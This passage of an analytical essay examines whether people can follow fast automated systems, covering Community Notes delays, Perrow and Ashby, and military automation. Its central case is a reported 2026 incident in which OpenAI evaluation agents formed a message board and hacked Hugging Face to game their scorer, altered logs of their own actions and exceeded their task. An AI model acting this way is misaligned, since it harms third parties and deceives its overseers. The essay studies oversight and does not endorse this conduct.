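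Much of the delay comes after someone has noticed the problem. For posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before the first note and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict on it. Almost 88% of notes never received enough ratings for a verdict. *Better with Experience* (2026) found that the first health note came sooner, after 6.1 to 7.1 hours depending on the type of post, but raters took about as long as in the earlier study. In the condition D + U + C + A ≤ W, detection (D) can take minutes while choosing a response (C) takes hours, because many people have to agree on it.

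Having AI write notes does little to speed up the ratings. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers improved speed and coverage, while people still decided which notes readers see. In the field test in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), notes that reached helpful status took a median of 5.9 hours to do so when written by people and 7.4 hours when written by a language model. The model had to submit its notes later, so the difference may not reflect the quality of the writing.

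Volunteers are already struggling to keep up. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of notes submitted rose by 59% and the number of ratings per note fell by 35%, according to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), which implies that the total number of ratings grew by only about 3%. X's problem is volume, and faster writers make it worse unless more people rate the notes or each note needs fewer ratings.

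A platform can remove a post without waiting for volunteers to agree. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), a study of the records that platforms must file under the EU's Digital Services Act, found that 89% of TikTok's moderation decisions took effect on the day the user posted the content. The study measured delays in days, so "the same day" could mean two minutes or twenty hours. The records also leave out anything the platform missed. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure to illegal content* (2025), which combined records from five platforms with a simulation, concluded that the platforms were failing to reduce exposure to illegal content.

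Officials can issue a denial in minutes, as the White House did in 2025, but responding so quickly may damage their credibility. Allen (2020), in *Communicating Threat in an Era of Speed and Fetishised Technology*, argues that pressure to answer at once pushes governments into reactive and sometimes contradictory statements. She cites the confused American accounts of the bombing of an Afghan hospital in 2015. On 9 April 2025, two days after his staff had dismissed the tariff story as fake news, Trump announced a 90-day pause in some tariffs for every country except China. The denial may have been accurate at the time, but the announcement gave people less reason to trust the next one.

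### Whether beliefs change as fast as content spreads

The speed at which content can be made and spread doesn't show how quickly beliefs change. People retweeted the AP story 4,000 times, but some did so to ask whether it was a hoax. In the conversation experiments, opinions did change within 15 minutes, but the participants had agreed to talk about one subject, and most of the change had disappeared when the researchers followed up.

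Studies of real campaigns have found small effects or none. Eady and others (2023), cited by Schroeder and colleagues, studied the Russian Internet Research Agency's Twitter campaign around the 2016 US election. They found that 1% of users saw 70% of the campaign's content, and they detected no effect on opinions or turnout. More posts would not necessarily have made the campaign more effective, since most were already going to the same few people.

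Schroeder and colleagues reply that the agency also wanted to spread distrust and uncertainty, which a study of opinions and turnout may not capture. They add that its reliance on human staff limited how much it could produce and test, whereas a swarm could stay in a community for years and gradually shift its discussions. A change of 0.2 points a month, for example, would be too small for most studies to detect but add up to almost 5 points in two years if none of it faded.

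Whether such changes add up depends on how fast they fade. If the decline that Hackenburg and colleagues measured was steady over ten months, people kept about 83% of the effect from each month to the next. A campaign that adds *s* points a month would then level off at *s*/(1 − 0.83), or about six times *s*. The swarm that adds 0.2 points a month would level off at about 1.2 points. This estimate is rough, because people may forget most of an argument within weeks but keep the rest for years, in which case the remainders could accumulate. A swarm that surrounds someone with apparent friends might also have more lasting effects than one conversation with a stranger. Nobody has measured this, and a failure to find slow effects is not evidence that they exist.

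Even a small or temporary effect can matter when people have to act by a deadline. Suppose a false report that a polling station has moved starts to spread at eight in the evening before an election. A Community Note that took the average 15 hours would appear at eleven the next morning, after some voters had gone to the wrong place. Voters who believed the report for only a few hours could miss their chance to vote, and officials could not easily restore it after the polls closed.

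## When does the behaviour of many interacting systems become unintelligible?

Staff at Knight Capital could not tell which of their systems was trading, but regulators later explained what had gone wrong. Such temporary confusion is not enough to support the argument about machine conflict, which is that the behaviour of many interacting systems will make no sense to people. That could mean that people cannot follow events as they happen, cannot reconstruct them in time for the explanation to be useful, or cannot understand them at all.

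Comparing the rate of events with the time a person needs for each makes it fairly easy to show that people cannot follow a process live, but this may not matter. A four-cylinder car engine at 3,000 revolutions a minute fires 100 sparks a second, and drivers manage without following any of them.

Whether people can reconstruct events in useful time depends on the deadline. Evidence that they can't would be a case in which competent investigators had the records but finished too late to inform a decision. The regulators' report on the flash crash of 2010, for example, took nearly five months, which was soon enough for people writing new trading rules but too late to help anyone trading that afternoon.

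The claim that people cannot understand events at all is much harder to support. Investigators would have to fail even with complete records, good tools and as much time as they wanted, and somebody might still succeed later. A reasonable test of understanding is whether people can predict what the systems would do if something changed, for example if one program were removed.

### Why interactions are harder to understand than their parts

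In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of how people lose track of large technical systems. He classified systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly their parts are coupled. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling, which Caton also warned about, leaves people no slack to pause the process or improvise. Complex interactions therefore make a problem take longer to understand, while tight coupling shortens the intervention window. Perrow thought that a system with both properties would eventually have a serious accident however careful its operators were. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, even if they are rare.

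His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. They took more than two hours to stop the leak. Engineers have since explained the accident in detail, so the events could be understood, but the operators failed to follow them as they happened.

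Other researchers, including Todd La Porte, replied that aircraft carriers and air traffic control combine both properties and still have very few serious accidents. Perrow's categories are also hard to measure, so people are tempted to call a system complex only after something has gone wrong.

Programs can interact badly even if each has passed its tests. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a book about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to undercut it slightly. The other program set its price at about 1.2706 times the first seller's. After each round of updates, both prices had been multiplied by

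**0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268**

At that rate, the price of a $50 book passes $1 million after 42 rounds, and the real book's price reached $23.7 million. Testing either program against a fixed price would have found nothing wrong, because the growth came from the feedback between them. But the result was still intelligible, and Eisen worked out both rules by watching the prices for a few days.

Agents built on language models can form group habits that tests of a single agent miss. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had pairs of such agents play a game that rewarded both partners for choosing the same name. No agent could see the whole group, yet the groups settled on shared names. Groups could also develop a strong preference for one name when the agents showed none individually. Testing every combination of agents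 is impractical, since 1,200 agents can form 719,400 pairs.

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described a limit on control in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He used "variety" for the number of different states something can be in. Suppose a network can have six kinds of fault and its operator has two possible responses. Suppose also that, with either response, each kind of fault leads to a different result. Any particular result can then occur for at most one fault per response, or two faults altogether. However well the operator chooses, the six faults will leave her with at least three different results. With *D* disturbances and *R* responses,

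**number of different results ≥ D / R**

An operator who faces six disturbances, each needing a different response, needs six responses to get the same safe result every time. This is an example of the law of requisite variety, and interactions make the law harder to satisfy. Ten programs that can each be in four states have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, joint states. An operator with 20 procedures could be left with more than 52,000 different results.

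The law assumes that the same response to different disturbances gives different results. This isn't always true, so the law is less discouraging than it looks. Disconnecting all ten programs gives the same result from any of the million states, so the operator doesn't need to know which state they were in. Many of the states may also be equally harmless.

Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Cyber C2*, apply Ashby's idea to military operations in computer networks. They regard a system as complex once its variety exceeds a person's ability to comprehend its total state and operation. By this definition, better tools can make a system less complex for the person using them. The standard is demanding, since hardly anyone comprehends the total state of their own laptop. Salmond and colleagues consider cyberspace largely inscrutable because it has great variety, changes easily and moves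 fast, but they offer this as a judgement and do not measure it. They also accept that computer systems are easier to examine than most other things people deal with.

The individual systems may also be hard to understand. Each bookseller's program followed a one-line rule, but nobody can find such a rule by reading the billions of parameters in a language model. In *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) argue that autonomous machines cannot share an understanding of a situation with the people they work with, partly because the machines lack requisite variety. They also warn that studying people and machines separately may miss what the whole group does. Their argument is conceptual, so it needs testing on a real group of agents.

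### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented test so far is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well agents can exploit software flaws. Tens of thousands of agents worked on separate tasks and should have had no contact with each other. Some of them improvised a message board, and many of its users later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

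*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR took no payment for the investigation, but OpenAI supplied free use of its models, set the scope and could remove confidential details from the report.

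The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin leaving notes for one another |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to an evaluation whose agents are using a message board; they let it continue |
| 5 July | Staff investigate an outage that heavy agent activity has caused |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cyber evaluations |
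| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it |
| 19 July | A separate alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in public |
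| 26 August | OpenAI and the independent investigators publish their reports |

The board received a message or file about every six seconds from the evening of 8 July to the end of 13 July. If a person needed a minute to interpret each one, about ten people would have had to read continuously to keep up. But someone could have noticed the attack without reading everything. By the afternoon of 11 July, around 60% of the messages and files concerned Hugging Face. A person who picked five at random would have had about a 1% chance (0.4⁵) of finding none about the attack.

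OpenAI does not describe anyone reading the board during the attack, so the incident is poor evidence that people could not have followed it. The attack was also slow compared with a market crash. OpenAI estimates that the agents took just under 13 hours to go from running their first commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrative access to several groups of machines. A security team that knew what was happening could have done a lot in that time.

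OpenAI's staff had some of the necessary information weeks earlier but did not see what it meant. In late June, on-call staff knew that agents were using a message board and advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. In early July, the managers responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not realise that the agents' communication mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Knight's staff had similarly failed to act on the 97 emails that mentioned their faulty program.

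OpenAI reacted too late to stop the attack, which had ended a week earlier. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, but most of the agents had already stopped by then, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. OpenAI was more successful at preventing a repeat, and it acted before it had a full explanation. It stopped the running ExploitGym evaluations soon after investigating the alert of 19 July, had shut down the workloads of the model family involved by 23 July, and stopped training the main model two days later. The detailed reports came out a month after that.

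### How investigators made sense of the record

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the lengths of the two reports as 37 and 91 pages. The record behind the independent report included about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, each about three quarters of an English word. Even if the transcripts averaged a million tokens each, a person reading 220 words a minute would need about 74,000 hours, or 37 working years, to read them all.

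Individual messages were also hard to understand. The first on the main board ended with "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent that wrote it was asking for help because the flaw it was supposed to exploit produced output that no other part of the program used. Agents called each other "poisoned" if they had already seen the answer to their task in a way they expected to disqualify them. Other agents often seemed to understand such messages at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks, and so already had much of the context.

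The agents' conventions changed so quickly that anyone who had learned how the board worked on 9 July would have had to learn parts of it again by 13 July. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent found the main list too crowded and apparently invented mailboxes again, and this time others copied the idea. The investigators counted about 19,500 messages that had used mailboxes by the end of 13 July. That day, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing messages cryptographically.

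However, the shorthand was mostly compressed English, not a secret language. The investigators could interpret much of it by tracing a message to the agent that wrote it and reading the reasoning around it. They tested the tracing on 100 random messages and found the exact action that produced the message in 93 cases. They at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project, and learned on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. They still could not interpret some phrases.

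The investigators also had to estimate when each action happened, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. They based these estimates on moments when an agent had looked up the time. In about 139,000 checks against known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

Incomplete data misled the investigators at first. The roughly 285 transcripts they studied on their first two visits covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. On their third visit they had nearly all of it, and only then discovered that agents had altered the record of some of their own actions. The investigation took six days on OpenAI's premises, spread over two and a half weeks, plus further time to write and revise. It did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*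 reports that METR thinks a full investigation of that kind could take weeks or months.

The agents' general purpose was easier to identify than its details. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping what it could do. OpenAI's August report also describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

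The explanations overlap. An AI tool classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, labelling 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. The difference still matters for prevention, because removing solutions from the internet would do little to deter an agent looking for information about the scorer.

Much of this effort rested on a mistaken belief that the scorer would read the agents' transcripts to check how they had found the answer. The agents had drawn this conclusion from a research paper about ExploitGym, but Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never used such a check. An engineer who examined only the real scorer would have been baffled to see hundreds of agents trying to fool a check that didn't exist. Their behaviour makes sense once one knows what they expected, and the main evidence for that is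 what they wrote while working.

The incident therefore gives little support to the claim that people cannot understand such groups at all. Within six weeks, outsiders had explained the main events and most of the motives, though the details of many agents' plans remained unclear. They had not shown that they could predict what a similar group would do, which would be a stricter test.

### Reading what models write as they reason

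Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. This is easier to interpret than the numbers inside the model, and both investigations depended on it. According to OpenAI, the agents wrote very explicitly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that an action was outside their task and went ahead anyway. The researchers found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which an agent tried to.

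Reading the reasoning can also reveal trends that counts of actions would hide. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, had risen sharply. These findings came from reviews after the incident, when OpenAI knew what to look for.

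A model's written reasoning may not fully explain why it acts. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and others at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. A model may also need written reasoning more for a long attack than for a multiple-choice question, and so would leave more evidence.

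Training can make the reasoning less informative. Baker and others at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing about it. OpenAI therefore tries to avoid training on chains of thought, according to Wijk and colleagues. The investigators of the July incident searched for agents that had manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. They were unsure why they found none, since a scorer with the full transcript could have read the reasoning too.

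Wijk and colleagues found that agents had tampered with the record of their actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, by making a command or its output appear different from what it really was. All the cases they saw were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, by contrast, says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues say their transcripts contained the altered outputs. The two reports may be describing different logs, but neither explains the discrepancy.

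### How far people can rely on AI-made summaries

There is a good case that large groups of agents will be easier to investigate than groups of people. Agents can leave a record of almost every message and a written account of what each one was thinking, which police would not normally have for 700 human burglars who planned a break-in together. AI tools can search such records far faster than people can. An overseer also may not need to know much of what is in them. Hugging Face could revoke a stolen password without knowing which agent had found it or why, and a bank customer can dispute a wrong payment without understanding the software that made it.

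Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and classify the transcripts, at an estimated cost of about $400,000 in free credits. They say a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. Wiener's worry that people would understand a machine only after it had finished its task applies here, but AI probably shortened the delay from years to weeks.

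The tools also made errors that the investigators took some time to notice. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators also had 15 messages about the attack traced in their early, incomplete set of transcripts. The search identified who wrote three of them. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and identified who wrote six.

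GPT-5.6 Sol also made errors of judgement, often adopting the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking description, but its summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second copy of the model to review the case, which did not correct the bias. The second copy suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

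GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, accounting for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific case of it lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. A model from another developer might have been a more independent reader, though it could share some of the same weaknesses.

People can check part of a summary without reading the whole record. Suppose an overseer picks *n* statements at random, compares them with the transcripts and finds no errors. She can then be about 95% confident that the error rate is below

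**3 / n**

If she checks 60 statements, the rate of false ones could still be as high as 5%. The tools in this investigation produced well over a thousand pages. At ten statements a page, 5% would be 500 false statements. Checking what a summary contains also doesn't reveal what it leaves out. An early search for deception missed the altered records of agents' actions, which the investigators found only through further analysis on their last visit.

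AI-made summaries are therefore more trustworthy on some questions than on others. People can check the record to see who wrote a message or when, and the investigators measured how often their methods got this right. An agent's intent to deceive is harder to check, because two careful readers may disagree about the same passage. An overseer may need to know that intent when deciding whether to stop a group of agents.

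She would also have less time than the investigators, who had weeks to reread the transcripts and correct their mistakes. In an attack that develops over 13 hours, she might have to act on a summary that nobody had checked. A false warning on 11 July would have interrupted an OpenAI evaluation. A tool that favoured the agents might have told her that the others on the board had approved the work, and she would have let the attack continue.

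## Does competition force people out of real-time decisions?

Stopping its agents would have interrupted only one evaluation for OpenAI, but a commander who pauses her defences to find out what they are doing may lose a ship. For this reason, Adams and Husain expected rivals to take people out of fast decisions even if neither side liked the result. Their argument holds only if speed brings an advantage and that advantage outweighs the risks. There is good evidence that speed helps in short, well-defined tasks, but little that it decides wars. Whether it is worth the risk depends largely on who suffers when an automated system goes wrong.

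### A game between two rivals

Suppose warships from two countries patrol the same strait. Each country can either have an officer approve every shot (*review*) or let software fire by itself (*automate*). The scores in the table are invented, and higher is better.

| Assumption | Both review | Only one automates | Both automate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents cost nothing | 3 each | Automating side 4, reviewing side 1 | 2 each |
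| Each automating side pays 1.5 for its own accidents | 3 each | Automating side 2.5, reviewing side 1 | 0.5 each |
| Half of that cost falls on the rival | 3 each | Automating side 3.25, reviewing side 0.25 | 0.5 each |

If accidents don't reduce the payoffs, a country does better by automating, whether or not its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 against a rival that reviews, and 2 instead of 1 against a rival that automates. Game theorists call automation a *dominant strategy*. Both countries therefore automate and get 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had kept their officers.

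If each country that automates expects to lose 1.5 from its own accidents, reviewing is the better choice whatever the rival does. A country that reviews gets 3 rather than 2.5 if its rival reviews, and 1 rather than 0.5 if its rival automates. But some accidents hurt the other side, as when a ship's software sinks a foreign fishing boat. If half the losses fall on the rival, a country that automates loses only 0.75 from its own accidents, and automating is again the better choice whatever the rival does. When both automate, each also loses 0.75 from its rival's accidents and ends up with 0.5.

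Before accidents, automating adds 1 to a country's score whatever its rival does. If its accidents cost *c* in total and it bears a share *s* of that cost, its net gain from automating is

**1 − s × c**

With *c* at 1.5, a country gains from automation unless it bears more than two thirds of the harm. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three airmen. Those mistakes harmed the side that owned the missiles, which gave it a strong reason to be careful. The NotPetya malware, by contrast, did much of its damage to companies in countries its makers had no reason to protect.

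The countries in the game meet only once, whereas real rivals meet repeatedly. If half the harm from accidents falls on the rival, and each country would respond to a breach of restraint by automating permanently, a country that automates first gains 0.25 once and loses 2.5 in every later round. Restraint is then the better choice as long as the chance of another round is above about 9%. But the rival has to notice the breach, and nobody can see from another ship whether a gun waits for an officer's approval, because that is a software setting.

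In these scores, slowness also harms every country equally, but countries can reduce that harm. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles on submarines that were hard to find, which made it less urgent to launch within minutes of a warning. If a reviewing country could hold out well enough to score 2.5 instead of 1 against an automated rival, it would do better to keep reviewing even if accidents did no harm.

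Countries also make separate choices for different forces, and their leaders have to guess the scores. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) observes that much of the debate about military AI assumes the nature of war doesn't change, as does using a table of fixed scores.

### What the DASH experiments measured

American planners treat the advantage of speed as settled. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint to ensure mission* (Henley, 2026), written for an Air Force public affairs office, starts from the premise that US forces "must make decisions faster than any adversary". The Air Force has tested how much faster they could decide in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams, mostly from private companies, build planning tools, and the organisers compare the results with those of military crews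 working without the tools.

In the second experiment, in August 2025, people and AI tools chose weapons for a set of targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the tools produced ten in about eight seconds, and calculates a 400-fold difference in speed. That figure compares the time per plan, so it includes the tools' extra plans. A commander who needs only one set of options would get it about 120 times faster.

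The plans were not all usable. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people, but Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, told reporters that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of infrared-guided weapons proposed for the wrong weather. Such errors are easy to miss. Henley reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute checking each solution would need five hours for a single problem, so most of the delay has moved from writing plans to checking them.

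The best-known figures come from the third experiment, in September 2025. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that the tools made recommendations up to 90% faster than traditional methods. It rates 97% of the best tool's plans as viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of people's. People typically took about 19 minutes. A 90% reduction would bring that to just under two minutes, though Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team behind DASH, said the tools could produce plans in less than one minute.

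Henley does not say what made a plan "valid", who judged it or how many plans the judges saw. The errors in the earlier experiment suggest that valid plans were those that would work with the available weapons and in the existing conditions. This is useful to measure, but such a plan can still lose to an opponent who expects it, or involve attacking something that a government would rather leave alone.

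The comparison also put the people at a disadvantage. In *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately given them unfamiliar problems and put them under time pressure. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company whose tool scored 97% had reformatted all the data and rewritten the narrative parts for its software beforehand. In a war, somebody would have to keep doing that as the data changed. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

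Writing possible plans is only one of 13 steps that the Air Force identifies in producing a plan it can carry out. If a step takes a fraction *f* of the total time and a tool makes that step *k* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

**1 / (1 − f + f/k)**

If all 13 steps took equally long, doing one of them ten times faster would make the whole process only about 7% faster. Doing three of them ten times faster would make it about 26% faster.

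The Air Force has begun to combine tools for identifying what can be done about a target, choosing weapons and writing a full plan. It tested the combination in May 2026 in an experiment called MASH. Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and now completed five or six in the same time. Some of the gain may have come from a week's practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026), Ohlund described a significant acceleration, but his team was still analysing the data.

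Ohlund also pointed out that an air battle manager has no authority to order an attack in space or on a computer network. Her job is to prepare options for a general, and the software helps her do that sooner but doesn't make the general decide any faster.

The published accounts of DASH and MASH don't report that the faster teams won more battles. In a more direct test in August 2020, a program built by Heron Systems fought an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator and won all five dogfights. The program had perfect information about its opponent's position, and it made head-on gun attacks that safety rules forbid in training. Speed and precision clearly help in a fight that lasts seconds and has one obvious goal, but few military decisions are like that.

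### Boyd's cycle is about more than speed

The belief that the faster side wins often rests on Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The political scientist James Johnson argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) that this belief comes from misreading Boyd. In the popular version, the cycle is a simple race, but Boyd's fuller version, which he presented in 1995, has feedback between the steps and puts most weight on orientation.

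Orientation is how people make sense of what they observe, using their culture and experience as well as new information. It also affects what they look for, so a mistake in orientation spoils the rest of the cycle. An army that completes the cycle every two seconds instead of every ten minutes acts 300 times as often, so if its software has mistaken a radar fault for an attack, it repeats that mistake at the same rate.

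The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov is a good example of what orientation adds. In September 1983, an early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. He judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, which he could not have learned from the satellite data. This is only one case, though, and another officer might have reasoned differently.

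Johnson reports that Boyd's critics find his cycle too simple, hard to test and of little use outside air combat, for instance in a nuclear crisis or a civil war. Boyd's defenders answer that he meant it as an analogy for how commanders adapt, not as a tested theory. If the defenders are right, the cycle can remind planners that understanding matters, but it can't show that either speed or understanding wins wars.

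Johnson goes further than Boyd and argues that machines cannot perform orientation effectively or reliably, even to assist people. This was easier to defend in 2022, when he was writing about programs that found patterns in large datasets. In DASH 3, the best tool handled unfamiliar problems better than the people did, although its makers had prepared the data. Some decisions also need little further orientation. For example, a ship's crew that has confirmed it is under missile attack doesn't need to understand the enemy's culture better before firing at the next missile.

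Supporters of automation can also accept Boyd's point but draw the opposite conclusion. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant in DASH 3, said that using more AI would free time for "the human aspects of warfare". If software cuts planning from 19 minutes to one, a commander could use the other 18 to think. But as in the game, if her rival uses the saved time to attack, she has a reason to use hers to shoot back instead.

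Johnson is more persuasive when he argues that limiting automation to small tactical decisions won't contain its effects. A commander who decides whether to retaliate relies on information that software has already filtered and classified, so she may have given up part of the decision without noticing. The loss of one patrol boat can also matter to a whole government. A country might therefore automate only its ships' guns and still end up leaving a strategic decision to machines.

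### Cheaper predictions and harder judgements

In *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in *International Security*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) expect AI to make people more important in war rather than simply replace them. Their argument comes from economics. When one good becomes cheaper, the goods people use with it become more valuable, as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. AI makes predictions cheaper, which raises the value of the good data and *judgement* an army needs to use them. By judgement, they mean deciding what outcomes are worth.

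A decision to shoot at an unidentified aircraft involves both. If *p* is the probability that it is hostile, *m* the cost of letting an attacker through and *e* the cost of shooting down an innocent aircraft, the crew should fire when

**p × m > (1 − p) × e**

If shooting down an airliner is 20 times as bad as letting an attacker through, the crew should fire only when *p*, the probability that the aircraft is an attacker, is above 95%. If civilian flights have stopped and the mistake would be only twice as bad, 67% is enough. Software can estimate *p* in milliseconds, but someone still has to set that ratio and notice when it changes.

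In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, an earlier version of the argument, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) predict where automation will work. Machines can take over where goals are clear and data is plentiful, as in logistics. Where goals are clear but data is poor, as in some targeting, an army can automate but risks hitting the wrong people. Planning often has plenty of data but needs difficult judgements, so they expect people and machines to share the work, much as happened in DASH. Strategy and command, where data is sparse and the judgements are hardest, should remain with people.

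An enemy can also shift the conflict toward tasks that machines do badly. If one side's software becomes good at finding tanks, the other may stop using tanks, feed the software false data or try to divide the alliance that operates it. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect long, inconclusive wars rather than rapid ones between robots. This would count against Adams's view that slow countries must lose, since a weaker side could prolong a war that its enemy had hoped to win quickly.

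Even if Goldfarb and Lindsay are right, people could still lose control of individual fast decisions. They say that armies can automate a decision when someone can specify in advance what to do in each situation. A Phalanx crew makes its judgement when it switches the gun to automatic. That judgement may matter more than ever, but the crew cannot change it in the second before the gun fires.

Before working with Lindsay, Goldfarb studied automated decisions with fellow economists Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans. They found that the effect of better predictions on the importance of judgement depends heavily on whether those predictions make automated decisions possible, according to the abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. Even where human judgement remains valuable, armed forces may fail to use it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop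 and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that people may rely on a machine even when the evidence contradicts it. A government that overestimates the advantage of speed could also remove its reviewers before it learns how useful they were.

These arguments suggest that competition removes people from decisions that are urgent, frequent and easy to specify beforehand, most clearly in missile defence. They give much less reason to expect competition to remove people from decisions about whom to fight and when to stop.

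### How a flash war could start

The most serious risk is a flash war that neither government ordered. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst who helped draft the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, popularised the term by analogy with the flash crash of 2010. In *Army of None* (2018) he argued that an arms race in speed could make such a war possible. Between the two countries in the strait, such a war might go as follows.

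1. Both countries deploy automated boats during a period of tension. Each keeps its software secret, so nobody has tested the two systems together.
2. A boat makes an unexpected move, perhaps because of a faulty sensor.
3. The other country's boats classify the move as hostile and fire a warning shot, as their designers intended.
4. The first country's boats detect gunfire and return it.
5. Each response becomes the other side's next signal, and nearby boats and aircraft join in because they share the same data.
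6. Officers learn of the fight after boats have sunk. Their governments now have to decide what to do about real losses, and neither may believe that the other's attack was an accident.

After the second step, the sequence can continue without a malfunction. As with the two booksellers on Amazon, the danger comes from how the two sets of rules combine. Suppose one side responds with 0.9 times the force it detects and the other with 1.3 times. Each round of two responses multiplies the force by 0.9 × 1.3, or 1.17, so after 20 rounds it is 23 times as great. If each response takes two seconds, the 20 rounds last 80 seconds. If an officer reviews each response for ten minutes, the rounds last nearly seven hours, which is long enough for someone to telephone the other side. The rules are equally aggressive in both cases, but automation removes the time people would need to notice the escalation.

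The risk of a flash war also changes the game. In the earlier table, accidents lower a country's score by the same amount whether or not its rival has automated, but a flash war, the worst kind of accident, happens only when both have. If that risk lowers each country's score by 1.5 and other accidents don't lower it at all, two automated countries get 0.5 each. A country facing an automated rival now does better to keep reviewing, which gets it 1, but a country facing a reviewing rival still does better to automate, which gets it 4. This is a game of chicken. Each country has a reason to automate first and convince the other that it won't go back, much as a driver might throw away the steering wheel to show that he can't swerve.

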